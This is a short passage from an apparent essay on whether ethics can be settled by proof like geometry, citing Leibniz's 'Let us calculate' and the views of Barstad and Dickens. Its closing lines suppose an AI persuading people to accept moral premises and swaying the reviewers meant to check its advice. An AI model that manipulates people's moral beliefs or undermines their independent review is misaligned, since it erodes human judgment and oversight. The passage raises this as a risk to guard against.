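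In the seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped that people could one day reason about morals much as they do about geometry, and that when they disagreed they would say "Let us calculate". Barstad, who quotes him, is agnostic about how far methods like proof can extend beyond mathematics. Dickens thinks proofs would work for only some questions in moral philosophy. A valid proof in ethics also needs moral premises, and an AI could persuade people to accept those.

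Refusing to listen to moral arguments would keep existing moral mistakes in place. Arguments helped turn people against slavery, for example. A community that adopts an AI's moral advice could at least do so for a limited period and keep the decision reversible. But a later review would help only if the reviewers could think about the question without the same AI persuading them again.
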